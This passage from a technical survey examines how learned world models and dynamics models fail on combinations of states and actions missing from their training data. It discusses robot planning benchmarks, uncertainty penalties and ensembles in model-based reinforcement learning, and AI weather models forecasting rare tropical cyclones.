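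Göring and colleagues point out that a library which fails even on the training data is probably missing important terms. But a good fit to the training data doesn't show that the library is complete. The quadratic formula for the Duffing force, for example, fits well near the left valley but has no right valley. The method of Trede and colleagues assumes that the control parameter enters the equations in a single, simple way and affects only a few of the rates.

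Researchers may not know how many attractors a real system has, so they can't tell which basins are missing from their recordings. They can still withhold some of their recorded data, as some have done with storms when training weather models, but this tests only behaviour that someone has already observed.

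## Tests of world models on unfamiliar combinations of states and actions

Robot world models often learn from recordings of an expert doing one task, and an expert tends to act similarly each time it reaches a given state. The recordings then contain few examples of other actions in that state, even if those actions are common in other states. World models often predict the effects of these unfamiliar combinations of state and action badly, particularly when the robot touches something.

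### Predicting the expert instead of the action

Write π(a | s) for the probability that the expert chooses action a in state s, and T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that s′ comes next. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, point out that the next states in the expert's recordings follow

T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a)·π(a | s) da.

The integral averages over the expert's actions, so T^π describes what usually happens next in state s. A model that has learned only T^π makes the same prediction whatever action it receives. Such a model can still have zero training error if the expert always takes the same action in a given state.

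Suppose a motor drives a pendulum, so that the angular acceleration is −c·sin θ + a, where θ is the angle and a is the motor's push. In every recording, a controller brakes the pendulum with a = −2ω, where ω is the angular velocity. Since a + 2ω is then always zero, adding any multiple of it to the law changes none of the predictions for the recorded data. Subtracting it once gives −c·sin θ − 2ω, a law in which the motor has no effect. Subtracting it twice gives −c·sin θ − a − 4ω, in which the motor pushes the wrong way. Both laws are additive, like the true one, so assuming additivity doesn't rule them out. Dong and Ma's theorem about additive models doesn't apply because the action is a fixed multiple of the velocity.

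In principle, small variations in the expert's actions are enough to identify the true law. If the controller adds random amounts of about 0.01 to its pushes, the other two laws no longer fit exactly. But the law that ignores the motor has a typical error of only 0.01, so learning what the motor does reduces the training error very little.

An agent that plans with a world model compares the predicted outcomes of several actions, including ones the expert would not have taken. If two actions lead to different outcomes from the same state, a model that ignores the action must be wrong about at least one of them.

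### Familiar parts in rare combinations

AnyGoal is a benchmark for this problem that changes the goals of four simulated tasks while keeping the physics the same. In TwoRoom, an agent passes through a gap between two rooms. In Push-T, it pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. In Insert-Peg, a robot arm puts a peg into a slot. In Cube, another arm picks up a cube and moves it.

In Push-T, the expert nearly always moves towards the block when far from it. In a variant called Avoid-T, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block, so it often moves away from the block. The training data include each of the positions and actions in Avoid-T (marginal coverage), but many of the combinations are rare (poor joint coverage).

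Nam and colleagues checked the marginal coverage of all eight variants. They compared each variable, or small group of variables such as the coordinates of a position, with the training data in three ways:

- at least 99% of the variant's values had to lie within the training range (they skipped this check for some angles);
- at least 95% had to be no further from the training average, allowing for correlations, than 99% of the training values are;
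- at least 95% had to lie where the estimated density of training data was above a low threshold.

Every variant passed every check. The team then estimated the density of complete combinations of states and actions to measure how many of each variant's combinations were common in training. Each combination has between 4 and 33 numbers, and density estimates are unreliable with that many variables, so these scores are only a rough guide.

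### Results when models receive the true state

The team trained two transformers and a small generative network to make predictions from the true positions and angles, so that none of them had to interpret images. A planner then used each predictor to search for actions that would lead to a state reached 25 steps later in a recording. The planner succeeded if it came close to that state within 50 steps.

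The table gives the range of results across the three predictors. The last column is the ratio of the mean squared error after one prediction (five simulation steps) to the same error on the base task.

| Variant | New goal | Success on base task | Success on variant | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Free space** | | | | |
| TwoRoom Route | Follow a triangular route | 99–100% | 100% | 0.01–1.03 |
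| Avoid-T | Reach a corner without touching the block | 89–93% | 99–100% | 1.2–1.3 |
| Avoid-Peg | Move around the box without touching the peg | 71–74% | 81–92% | 0.08–1.5 |
| Cube-Hop | Move the gripper but not the cube | 21–30% | 58–95% | 0.06–30 |
| **Contact** | | | | |
| Stack-T | Push the block onto the target, turned the opposite way | 89–93% | 54–71% | 70–476 |
| Push-T Antigoal | Push the block away from the target | 89–93% | 76–81% | 13–52 |
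| Extract-Peg | Pull the peg out | 71–74% | 17–25% | 3.6–54 |
| Cube-Diagonal | Grip the cube by opposite edges | 21–30% | 11–19% | 0.6–1,026 |

In the free-space variants, planning succeeded at least as often as on the base task. In the contact variants, success fell for every predictor, and in 10 of the 12 cases the prediction error rose at least tenfold. The generative network's figure for Cube-Diagonal is only 0.6 because its predictions were already poor on the base task, where its error was about 1,000 times that of the transformers.

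The large ratios partly reflect very small errors on the base tasks. The 476-fold increase for Stack-T, for example, starts from an error of 0.000005. Planning can also tolerate some error. In Cube-Hop, the transformers' errors rose 14-fold and 30-fold, but their success rates also rose, because many paths through free space lead to the goal.

Some of the differences may come from the tasks themselves. Moving a gripper is easier than moving a cube, and pulling out a peg may be hard for any model to predict. Nam and colleagues trained models only on the base tasks, so they couldn't compare these results with those of models trained on the variants.

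The paper describes the variants as within reach of a model that has learned the dynamics. That is a fair expectation for free motion, but less so for Cube-Diagonal. The gripper's angle and the cube's angle are both familiar, but the training data don't show what happens when the gripper presses on the cube's edges, and predicting that takes some assumption about contact.

### Why free motion is easier

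A proposition in the same paper describes a favourable case, in which each part of the next state depends on only a few inputs. When the agent in Push-T isn't touching anything, its next position depends only on its own position and action. Dividing each of the seven numbers in the state and action into ten bins gives ten million combinations, but the agent's position and action are only four of those numbers, which gives 10,000. Because the block starts in different places, an expert heading for it passes through the same point in many directions, so the recordings may cover most of those 10,000 combinations.

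Let u_k be the inputs that determine part k of the next state, and let ε_k be the model's largest error in that part over the values of u_k in the training data. If every value of u_k that comes up in testing also occurs in training, for every k, the total error is at most

√(ε₁² + … + ε_K²),

however unfamiliar the complete combination is. The rules may differ between regimes, such as free motion, contact and grasping. The training data then have to cover the relevant inputs in each regime, and the model has to recognise which regime it is in.

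The proposition also assumes that the model uses only the relevant inputs, which training on expert recordings doesn't ensure. In Push-T, the direction of the block predicts the expert's action, so a model can rely on the block's position instead of the action. During contact, the block's motion depends on nearly every input, including the positions of both objects, the block's angle and the action, so the proposition offers little help.

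### Extra failures with images

Nam and colleagues also tested five world models that work from images. On Avoid-T, all three predictors given the true state succeeded at least 99% of the time. Among the image-based models, success fell from 85% to 27% for LeWorldModel, from 74% to 11% for DINO-WM and from 43% to zero for DriftWorld. A new combination of familiar positions can produce an unfamiliar image, so these models may infer the state incorrectly before they predict anything.

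The Sensorimotor World Model did much better on Avoid-T, succeeding 85% of the time on both the base task and the variant. It shares most of its architecture with LeWorldModel, but it is also trained to recover the action from successive states, so its description of a scene has to preserve the effects of actions. This training didn't solve the problem of contact, since the model's success rate fell to 32% on Stack-T and 51% on Push-T Antigoal.

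### Models that respond too little to steering

To find out whether models ignore actions in practice, Nam and colleagues gave LeWorldModel a recorded state and replaced the expert's action with other familiar actions. They measured the average change in the model's internal representation,

S(s) = average over a′ of ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖,

where φ is the representation, a is the recorded action and a′ is a replacement. In all four tasks, the change was smaller in regions where the task tightly constrained the expert's behaviour. This fits the idea that the model partly predicts the expert. But the true effect of an action can also vary from place to place, and the test doesn't compare the model's response with it.

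Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, tested a world model of a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and steers around an obstacle. They trained the model on images from drives without collisions. The data covered many positions near the obstacle but few steering commands there, because drives that steered into it were left out. A given steering command turns the vehicle at the same rate everywhere, but near the obstacle the model underestimated how much a change in steering would alter the next state, even for small changes.

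Safeguards meant to catch this error can also miss it. A common safeguard scores how unlike the training data a predicted next state is, and rejects the action if the score exceeds a threshold. If the model predicts that steering into the obstacle has almost the same result as steering past it, the dangerous action gets a low score. One detector used the distance to the nearest training examples, and its average score stayed below the threshold however far the team changed the steering. Another measured disagreement between several models. Its score sometimes fell as the steering became more unusual, because all the models shared the same bias.

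Yu and colleagues prove a condition for this kind of failure. Let d be the distance between an action and one in the data. Suppose the true next state changes by at least m·d and the predicted one by at most L·d, with L smaller than m. Suppose also that the detector's score changes by at most K times as much as the prediction, and that the familiar action's score is γ below the threshold. If the model is exactly right about the familiar action, then every action with

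E/(m − L) < d ≤ γ/(K·L)

passes the detector although its prediction error exceeds E, provided the assumptions hold up to that distance. For instance, if m = 1, L = 0.1, K = 1 and γ = 0.05, an action at distance 0.5 passes with an error of at least 0.45. If L were 0.9, the guaranteed range would end at a distance of about 0.06.

Their remedy penalises the model during training when it responds too weakly to changes of action in well-covered states. They tested this on a real robot, using an hour of recordings in which an operator steered the robot without collisions. The robot received random commands, and a filter replaced those that a detector rejected. Over 50 trials, the penalty raised the share of safe runs from 24% to 38%, from 90% to 100% or from 15% to 75%, depending on the detector. These results show better warnings but don't show that the model's predictions are accurate, because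 the penalty makes the model respond more strongly to actions without ensuring that the response is correct.

Adding the missing actions to the data is a more direct remedy. In *OpenWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) returned a simulated robot arm to states from its demonstrations and ran other actions from there. They tested video models on 160 starting states with 16 action sequences each, checking whether each predicted video was closer to the outcome of its own sequence than to the outcomes of the other 15. A model trained only on demonstrations passed 21% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. A model trained on the added actions passed 71% of the time, and its image error was 34.5% lower. This is good evidence that the missing actions limited the first model, though the test used the same kind of data as the second model's training. The test also covered only short predictions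 in a simulator, where returning to exactly the same state is easy.

### From hovering to forward flight

Training data can also cover two kinds of motion but not the transition between them. In *Dreaming Falcon*, Vytla, Kalavakolanu and colleagues (2025) trained two models of a simulated quadcopter. One was a recurrent network that predicted the next state directly. The other used a network to predict the total force and turning moment on the aircraft, then calculated the next state from these using the standard equations of motion.

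Both models predicted sequences from their training data well. Over 128 steps, the recurrent network's position error was typically 0.05 metres and the physics-based model's was 0.22 metres. But when the quadcopter changed from hovering to forward flight, both models' predictions rapidly drifted from its real path.

Most of the training data showed hovering, steady flight, or small oscillations around steady flight, with few transitions. Vytla and colleagues suspect that the models learned approximations that hold near steady conditions but not between them. Their explanation is plausible but untested, because they didn't retrain the models on data with more transitions.

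The equations of motion didn't prevent the failure. They determine how an aircraft responds to a given force, but the network still had to learn the forces from the same uneven data. Built-in knowledge had helped with the Duffing oscillator, where SINDy's library restricted the form of the unknown force itself.

### Errors in reading velocity from images

A world model can also fail because its estimate of the current state is wrong, for instance when it has to infer a velocity from several images. Training on more varied actions doesn't necessarily fix this.

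Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied models that compress observations into a list of numbers called a latent state and predict how it changes. They call such a model faithful if its latent state preserves all the information in the true state and

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

for every state s and action a. Here f is the true dynamics, f̂ the learned dynamics, and r the map from true states to latent states. Predicting from the latent state must give the same result as letting the system move and then computing its new latent state.

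Their measure, latent rollout consistency, runs the model from a recorded state with the recorded actions. After a given number of steps, it compares the predicted latent states with those computed from the real observations, using R² across many recordings. A faithful model scores 100% at every step. A model whose latent state never changes could also score highly, so the researchers tested how well they could recover positions and velocities from the latent states.

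Three world models, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, were trained on a pendulum, a two-jointed arm and a cart that swings up and balances a pole. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 often earned high rewards despite inaccurate rollouts. On the cart task, a version of TD-MPC2 that received true states earned 878 points, and one that received a single image at a time plus the true velocities earned 865. Their consistency after 30 steps was 83% and 5% respectively. A high reward is therefore weak evidence of an accurate world model. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 also learn a policy that chooses actions, and this policy may compensate for errors in the dynamics.

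By contrast, LeWorldModel's consistency after ten steps was 97% with images, but it earned only 151 points, compared with 757 when it received true states. Swinging up the pole takes longer than ten steps, and LeWorldModel has no learned policy to make up for errors in its plans.

All three models scored at least 95% after ten steps on the cart task when given true states instead of images, so narrow training data probably don't explain most of the errors they made with images. Supplying true velocities along with the images raised the ten-step score from 30% to 81% for TD-MPC2 and from 97% to almost 100% for LeWorldModel, but didn't help DreamerV3.

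In another test, the models received the full state, including velocities, after it had passed through a reversible nonlinear function, which scrambles the numbers but loses no information. With more than one layer of scrambling, LeWorldModel could no longer do the task because it had difficulty learning a usable description of the state.

Giving the model the true state helps separate these causes. If the errors disappear, the model was inferring the state incorrectly from its observations. If they remain only for rare combinations of states and actions, as in AnyGoal's contact variants, poor coverage in the training data is a more likely cause.

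### Whether coverage predicts errors

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) argue that poor coverage is the main cause of world models' errors. They trained a model with 350 million weights on images and actions from 200 simulated tasks and sorted its failures into three types. It could misread a scene, for example by redrawing an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from training. It could ignore the action. Its rollout could also include an impossible event, such as a ball in the video game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

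They also developed three warning signals that need no extra training:

- how much a predicted latent state changes when the model turns it into an image and back;
- how unstable the prediction is while the model generates it;
- how much repeated predictions from the same state and action differ.

The absolute correlation between each signal and rollout quality was about 0.8 on 9,000 held-out sequences. But the signals measure the model's behaviour, so these correlations don't directly show that poor coverage caused the errors.

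A comparison in the paper's appendix includes two direct measures of coverage. Each score in the table is the probability that a task the model fails gets a stronger warning than one it doesn't fail, so 0.5 is chance. A rollout counts as failed if it is no better than repeating the last real image.

| Predictor of failure | Ignored actions | Failed rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Change after conversion to an image and back | 0.89 | 0.92 |
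| Instability during generation | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Differences between repeated predictions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Amount of motion in the scene | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of training images for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Distance to the training examples predicts failure moderately well, but the number of images of a task hardly does, perhaps because many of them can show nearly the same thing. The amount of motion predicts failed rollouts about as well as the warning signals do. Coverage clearly matters, but these results don't support the paper's stronger claim that such errors are inherently a matter of coverage.

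### Whether more data prevent the errors

Hansen and Wang first rebalanced the existing data by sampling every task equally often. The 20 tasks with the most images had supplied 26% of the total, and the 20 with the fewest only 0.7%. In the cleanest comparison, two models differed only in how the last stage of training sampled data for the dynamics. Sampling tasks equally roughly doubled the improvement in rollout quality, from 0.42 to 0.88 decibels, and made the model more sensitive to actions. The gain was modest, since ten decibels correspond to a tenfold reduction in squared error.

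They then collected 50 trajectories for each of ten new tasks and continued training. In the table, rollout quality is relative to repeating the last image. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions without planning scored 0.118.

| Source of new data | Rollout quality (decibels) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| No movement commands | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
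| Actions with the strongest warning signals | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Before the extra training, predictions were much worse than repeating the last image. Most of this error came from the part of the model that encodes and redraws images. Retraining only the dynamics on random actions raised rollout quality to just −11.3 decibels, whereas retraining both parts raised it to +2.7 decibels. The original training data therefore fell short mainly in the kinds of images it covered.

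Data chosen by the warning signals improved planning without an expert, but even the best score was far below 1. Planning was worse with data from random actions or no movement than with no new data, although these data greatly improved the predicted images. The world model may not be the only cause of these results, because the planner starts its search from actions suggested by a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. Hansen and Wang measured planning in only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

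The benefit also depended on the test recordings. On recordings of experts, training on expert data gave better rollouts than training on human play, with 2.6 decibels for expert data and 2.2 for human play. On recordings of human play, the order reversed, with 3.0 decibels for expert data and 5.6 for human play.

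## What happens when a planner relies on a learned model where data are scarce

AnyGoal and experiments by Hansen and Wang showed that a world model's average prediction error is a poor guide to how well a robot will behave when it plans with the model. How much harm an error does depends on whether it grows during a rollout, whether the planner's search tends to select actions affected by it, and whether the chosen actions lead to states missing from the training data.

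Since 2018, researchers have tried to limit the harm with ensembles, short rollouts and penalties for uncertain predictions. These methods help near the training data, but most of them depend on uncertainty estimates, which matter most in unobserved regions and are least reliable there.

### How errors compound

Write eₖ for the distance between the predicted state and the true state after k steps with the same actions. Suppose the model's one-step error is never more than ε, and one step of the true system stretches the distance between two states by a factor of at most L. The next prediction is then within ε of where the true system would go from the predicted state, and that point is within L·eₖ of the true next state. So eₖ₊₁ ≤ ε + L·eₖ, and for a rollout that starts from the correct state,

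eₖ ≤ ε·(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) = ε·(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1) when L is not 1.

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this version of the bound, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a similar one for random systems. With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the bound after 25 steps is 0.98, almost 100 times the one-step error. With L = 1 it is 0.25, and with L = 0.9 it never exceeds 0.1. According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), L is usually above 1 for chaotic systems and for robots that handle objects.

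The formula often overestimates the error. L is the largest stretch anywhere, and a rollout may spend only a few steps where the stretching is that strong. The formula also adds the errors as if every one pushed in the worst direction. If L = 1 and the 25 errors are independent, average zero and have a typical size of 0.01, they add up to about 0.05 instead of 0.25.

But the formula can also give false reassurance, because ε has to cover the states the rollout visits, not just the recorded ones. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) shows the difference with a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at targets whose bullseyes move from side to side. The model predicts each image from the one before. A single image doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving, so the model misplaces the bullseyes, though it can predict everything else perfectly.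 In a rollout, the misplaced bullseyes make an image unlike any in the training data. The model makes more mistakes on that image, and within a few steps the targets in the predicted images fall apart.

This model had the lowest one-step error possible for its type. Another model made the same mistakes on real images but kept the targets intact in its rollouts, so a useful model and a useless one could have the same one-step error.

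Talvitie's remedy is to train the model on its own flawed predictions, with the true next state as the correct output. If the system is random, this training can penalise even a perfect model, for example when a coin lands heads in the recording and tails in the rollout.

In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) compared models trained only on one-step predictions with models trained on their own rollouts, using ten 20-second recordings of a four-legged robot and holding out each one in turn. After 368 steps, or about seven seconds, the one-step models had 5.9 times the error of the rollout-trained models and did worse on all ten recordings. Over a single step, the one-step models did slightly better on average. The recordings all show one gait on flat ground, so the result concerns long rollouts of familiar motion.

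### Why a planner picks overrated plans

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the model's estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, and that estimate is on average 3.2 standard deviations too high. The average overestimate is 1.5 standard deviations for ten plans and 4.9 for a million. Searching more plans can therefore raise the chosen plan's estimated value without raising its true value.

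A planner tends to choose plans that pass through regions where the model's errors are larger. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans that are equally good. 990 stay where data are plentiful, and the model's errors in valuing them have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten cross an unobserved region, where the standard deviation is 1. On average, the model overestimates the best-looking of the 990 by about 0.3 and the best-looking of the ten by about 1.5. The planner will choose one of the ten about 99% of the time. Even if all ten were worse than the rest by 1, it would still choose one of them about 60% of the time.

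In *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025), a model of a soft robot arm, trained without obstacles, predicted that the arm would pass straight through one. A planner using this model could therefore choose a shorter route that makes the arm hit an obstacle.

In practice, similar plans share much of their error, so searching 1,000 similar plans leads to less overrating than searching 1,000 unrelated ones. *Back on Track* (2026) keeps a robot's search close to the actions of an existing policy, because implausible actions take the world model outside its training data. This reduced the exploitation of model errors but didn't end it. A narrow search can also miss a good plan that is very different from what the existing policy would do.

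### How a new policy changes the inputs

A model can also fail after a change of policy even when the search doesn't favour the model's errors. Suppose a controller keeps a pendulum within 10° of hanging down, and a model trained on recordings of this motion is accurate in that range. We then use the model to train a policy that swings the pendulum upright. To succeed, the new policy must move the pendulum through 90° and 170°, where the model has no data.

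If the robot can keep running, the usual remedy is to run the new policy, add the recordings to the training data, retrain the model and improve the policy again. This tends to correct the model errors that misled the policy, because the robot reaches the states where the model was wrong and records what happens there. According to Talvitie, DAgger, an algorithm that Ross and Bagnell published in 2012, was the first practical method of this kind with a guarantee that doesn't require the hypothesis class to contain a perfect model.

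In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns to earn reward from a fixed set of recordings. No new data arrive to correct the model, so the method has to limit which states the policy visits.

### Ensembles and short rollouts

PETS, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, plans with an ensemble of networks instead of one. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, explain how this kind of ensemble separates two sources of uncertainty. Each network learns from a different random resampling of the data and predicts a normal distribution for the next state. A wide distribution indicates randomness in the system itself, while differences between the networks indicate a lack of data. A common measure of disagreement is

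u(s, a) = (1/M) · [‖f₁(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖² + … + ‖f_M(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²],

where f₁ to f_M are the networks' predictions and f̄ is their average.

PETS scores each plan by its average result across rollouts from the different networks, so an error in one network raises a plan's score less. With five networks whose errors were independent and of the same size, the top-scoring of 1,000 plans would be overrated by 1.4 standard deviations of a single network's error instead of 3.2, but the figure would stay at 3.2 if all five made the same error.

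MBPO (Janner and colleagues, 2019) limits how much model errors compound. It trains a policy mostly on model-generated data, but each rollout starts from a recorded state and lasts only a few steps. Rollouts usually get longer as training progresses. With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the error bound is 0.01 after one step and 0.16 after ten. *When to Trust Your Data* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compared one-step and ten-step rollouts on a simulated balancing task, using the same amount of model-generated data for each. MBPO needed more real experience to reach the same reward with ten-step rollouts.

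Because a learned model is not equally accurate everywhere, Frauenknecht and colleagues vary the length of rollouts instead of using one length for all of them. They stop each rollout when the networks' disagreement passes a threshold, so rollouts are longer where the networks agree more. Their method learned faster than MBPO on standard simulated robots and reached higher rewards.

### Penalties for uncertain predictions

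Two offline methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, discourage a policy from going where the model is uncertain. MOReL ends a rollout when uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward r with

r − λ·u,

where u is the estimated model error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A policy can then take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, which MOReL's threshold would prevent.

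If the error estimate u is never smaller than the model's true error, the penalised total reward is provably never higher than the true total, so it cannot make a policy look better than it is. The trained policy should also perform about as well as the one that collected the data, or better.

This guarantee is hard to use. Under its mildest assumption, and with a 1% discount per step on future rewards, λ is 99 times the largest possible reward. An error of 0.01 in the predicted probabilities therefore leads to a penalty almost as large as that reward. The theorem also needs an upper limit on the model's error in unobserved regions, which can't be derived from the data without further assumptions. In practice, MOPO estimates u from the variances that its networks predict.

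In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained walking policies for a four-legged robot on imagined rollouts of 100 steps, with a penalty, weighted by λ, for disagreement among five networks. With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the model but often collided with things or couldn't walk when tested on the true dynamics. With λ at 2 or above, the robot stood still or barely moved, while a value of 1 worked well. Since only the penalty's weight changed, this is good evidence that the policies trained with low λ were exploiting model errors.

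They also trained a policy on about an hour of recordings from the real robot and ran it on the hardware. Those recordings came from an expert controller and contained no falls or collisions. The penalty kept the new policy close to the recorded behaviour, so its success doesn't show that the model was accurate in situations the recordings didn't cover.

Penalties may also help for a reason unrelated to model error. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, which makes the penalty zero everywhere. The methods failed on most tasks, even though a perfect model would be expected to produce better policies.

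The cause was the short rollouts. These methods estimate the future reward for each state and action, called its value, and update that estimate using the value at the next state. If a rollout can reach a state only on its last step, the value there is used to update other values but is never corrected itself. The policy then moves toward whichever of these states has the most overestimated value. In one task, the learned values would have been correct only if rewards were around 100 million per step, but the actual rewards stayed below 10.

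Sims and colleagues argue that penalties work on the standard benchmark mainly because they happen to counteract this problem. If so, a high score for a penalised method is weak evidence that its uncertainty estimates are accurate.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

A linear model shows how the members of an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction. Suppose the prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in all the training data. Changing w₂ has no effect on the training error, so gradient descent leaves w₂ at its starting value. If the starting values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, and the true w₂ is 5, the models' predictions at x₂ = 1 differ by only about 0.01, but all of them are wrong by about 5. Larger starting weights would increase the disagreement without any change in the data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves the general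 version of this result for linear models with more weights than examples.

Deep networks often disagree outside their training region, but not reliably. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that networks for graph-structured data continued to agree after the inputs shifted and the networks' errors grew. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) describes a similar collapse in disagreement between models of the forces between atoms when the inputs were extremely far from the training data.

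Disagreement can be much too small even on familiar motion. Singh tested the released version of Li, Krause and Hutter's model and found that disagreement ranked its errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps. But only 4.6% of errors were within one standard deviation of the networks' predictions, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated normal distribution. The five networks share 89% of their weights, and the released code gives all of them the same averaged prediction as their next input, so their differences can't build up. When each network followed its own predictions, 33% of errors fell within that range. Disagreement also understates the error more as the rollout gets longer, by a factor of 6.6 at one step and 42 at 368 steps, so no single value of λ can correct it.

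In world models that work from images, disagreement can fall while the error grows. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the type of model that Dreamer agents use on four simulated tasks, starting rollouts from unfamiliar states. An ensemble that worked from positions and velocities became unstable, and its disagreement was high. Rollouts from the Dreamer-type models drifted back to familiar latent states, where disagreement was low although the predictions no longer matched the real system.

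For a trained agent, familiar states often have high rewards, so these rollouts can be too optimistic. A robot that is about to fall might recover in the rollout and keep running. Berger and colleagues treat the drift toward familiar states as an observation from plots, not a definitive finding.

In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) found that disagreement tracks error less well away from the training data. For an ensemble of five world models of a simulated running robot, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the actions came from a trained policy and 0.03 when they were random. A planner's search may include many actions unlike the trained policy's, so the higher figure probably overstates how well disagreement would guide planning. Adding a measure of distance from the training data slightly improved the ranking for these models,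 but the same formula slightly worsened it for two other kinds of world model.

### Using uncertainty to collect data

Uncertainty estimates can also show a robot where to collect more data. *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the networks' disagreement from the reward in imagined rollouts but adds it when the agent acts in the real environment. The policy therefore learns little from uncertain predictions, while the agent tests those with high predicted rewards. Adding this to existing methods raised average performance by 16.9% and 32.8% on two sets of tasks with known states, and by 9.6% on tasks with images.

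In the soft-arm study, exploring where the model was uncertain reduced prediction error by a factor of 4.6 compared with taking random actions. But this strategy does not direct a robot to places where the networks agree on a wrong prediction.

Better predictions don't always lead to better plans. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), training a model on 16 times as many episodes reduced its error 3.4-fold, but the planner's reward stayed the same. This may be because the remaining errors rarely changed which plan looked best.

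Exploration is also risky when an action can't be undone. *EMPIRIC* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own simulator programs and adjusts them to fit measurements. In a task where balloons burst if they hit the ceiling, the agent succeeded in all five runs when it explicitly accounted for uncertainty, and in three of five when it didn't. In one of the failures, it relied on a predicted clearance of 15 millimetres, although earlier balloons had overshot their predictions by more than that. The version that accounted for uncertainty rejected a release with a small margin because of its earlier prediction errors. Five runs are too few for a precise comparison, but using a record of measured errors avoids the problem of several networks agreeing on a wrong prediction.

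### Planning on real robots

Planning with world models now works on real robot arms, at least for simple tasks in a workspace that the training data cover well. In *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models*, Gao, Yang and Kingston (2026) trained a model on about 150,000 transitions, which an arm collected in eight hours, and used it to push a 5-centimetre cube across a table. Standard planners, which repeatedly adjust a set of action sequences towards the most promising ones, solved 23 of 30 problems. A tree search, which extends many branches, solved 29. Of the ten problems where the arm had to go round the cube before pushing it, the tree search solved nine and the standard planners solved five.

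On a simulated pushing task, increasing the number of predictions per plan from 750 to 45,000 raised a standard planner's success from 0 to 46 out of 50. In these experiments, more searching didn't lead the planner to choose plans that looked good only because of the model's errors. The simulated goals came from recorded demonstrations, so good plans lay close to the data, where errors are probably small compared with the real differences between plans. The planner also replanned from a new image after every few actions, which limits how long errors can compound.

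A model can become wrong when the robot changes, even if the task stays the same. In *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026), a real arm had an offset in its base joint that its joint sensors couldn't detect, and it missed its targets by 36 to 38 millimetres. The method estimated the offset by comparing the world model's predictions with what happened, then corrected the commands without retraining the model. The error fell to between 3.0 and 5.5 millimetres, about the same as the arm's normal variation. This worked because a simple change to the commands could compensate for the fault. The same method wouldn't help the planner predict how an unfamiliar object will move when the arm touches it.

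## Weather models on storms and records missing from their training data

Weather centres already use learned dynamics models in daily forecasting, and extreme weather can involve conditions that are rare or absent in the models' training data. In a controlled experiment, a model trained without strong tropical cyclones could not forecast them, but it kept some skill when the training data lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean. Researchers disagree about whether the models now in use also fail on record-breaking weather, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they score forecasts.

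### Why extremes are scarce in the data

An AI weather model takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts the state a few hours later. To forecast several days ahead, it uses each prediction as the input for the next, which makes the forecast a rollout without actions. FourCastNet, an early example, works in six-hour steps. It describes the atmosphere with 20 variables at points a quarter of a degree apart, or about 20 million numbers.

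The training data usually come from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with a physics-based model. The years from 1979 to 2015 contain about 54,000 six-hourly states. Because there are so few states and each contains so many numbers, practically every new day lies outside their convex hull, whether or not its weather is extreme.

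Extreme weather makes up very little of this data. Tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, as Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues note in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), so errors inside them barely affect a global average. Some events are missing altogether. Climate scientists use the term "gray swan" for an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the historical record.

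### A model trained without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether FourCastNet can learn about the strongest cyclones from weaker ones. Meteorologists rank tropical cyclones from Category 1 to 5 by wind speed, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at the centre. In ERA5, a central pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly corresponds to Category 3 or above, and one below 970 hPa to Category 5.

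The team prepared five training sets from the years 1979 to 2015:

- all the data;
- the data without any state in which the pressure fell below 988 hPa somewhere in the tropics, which removed 25% of the states;
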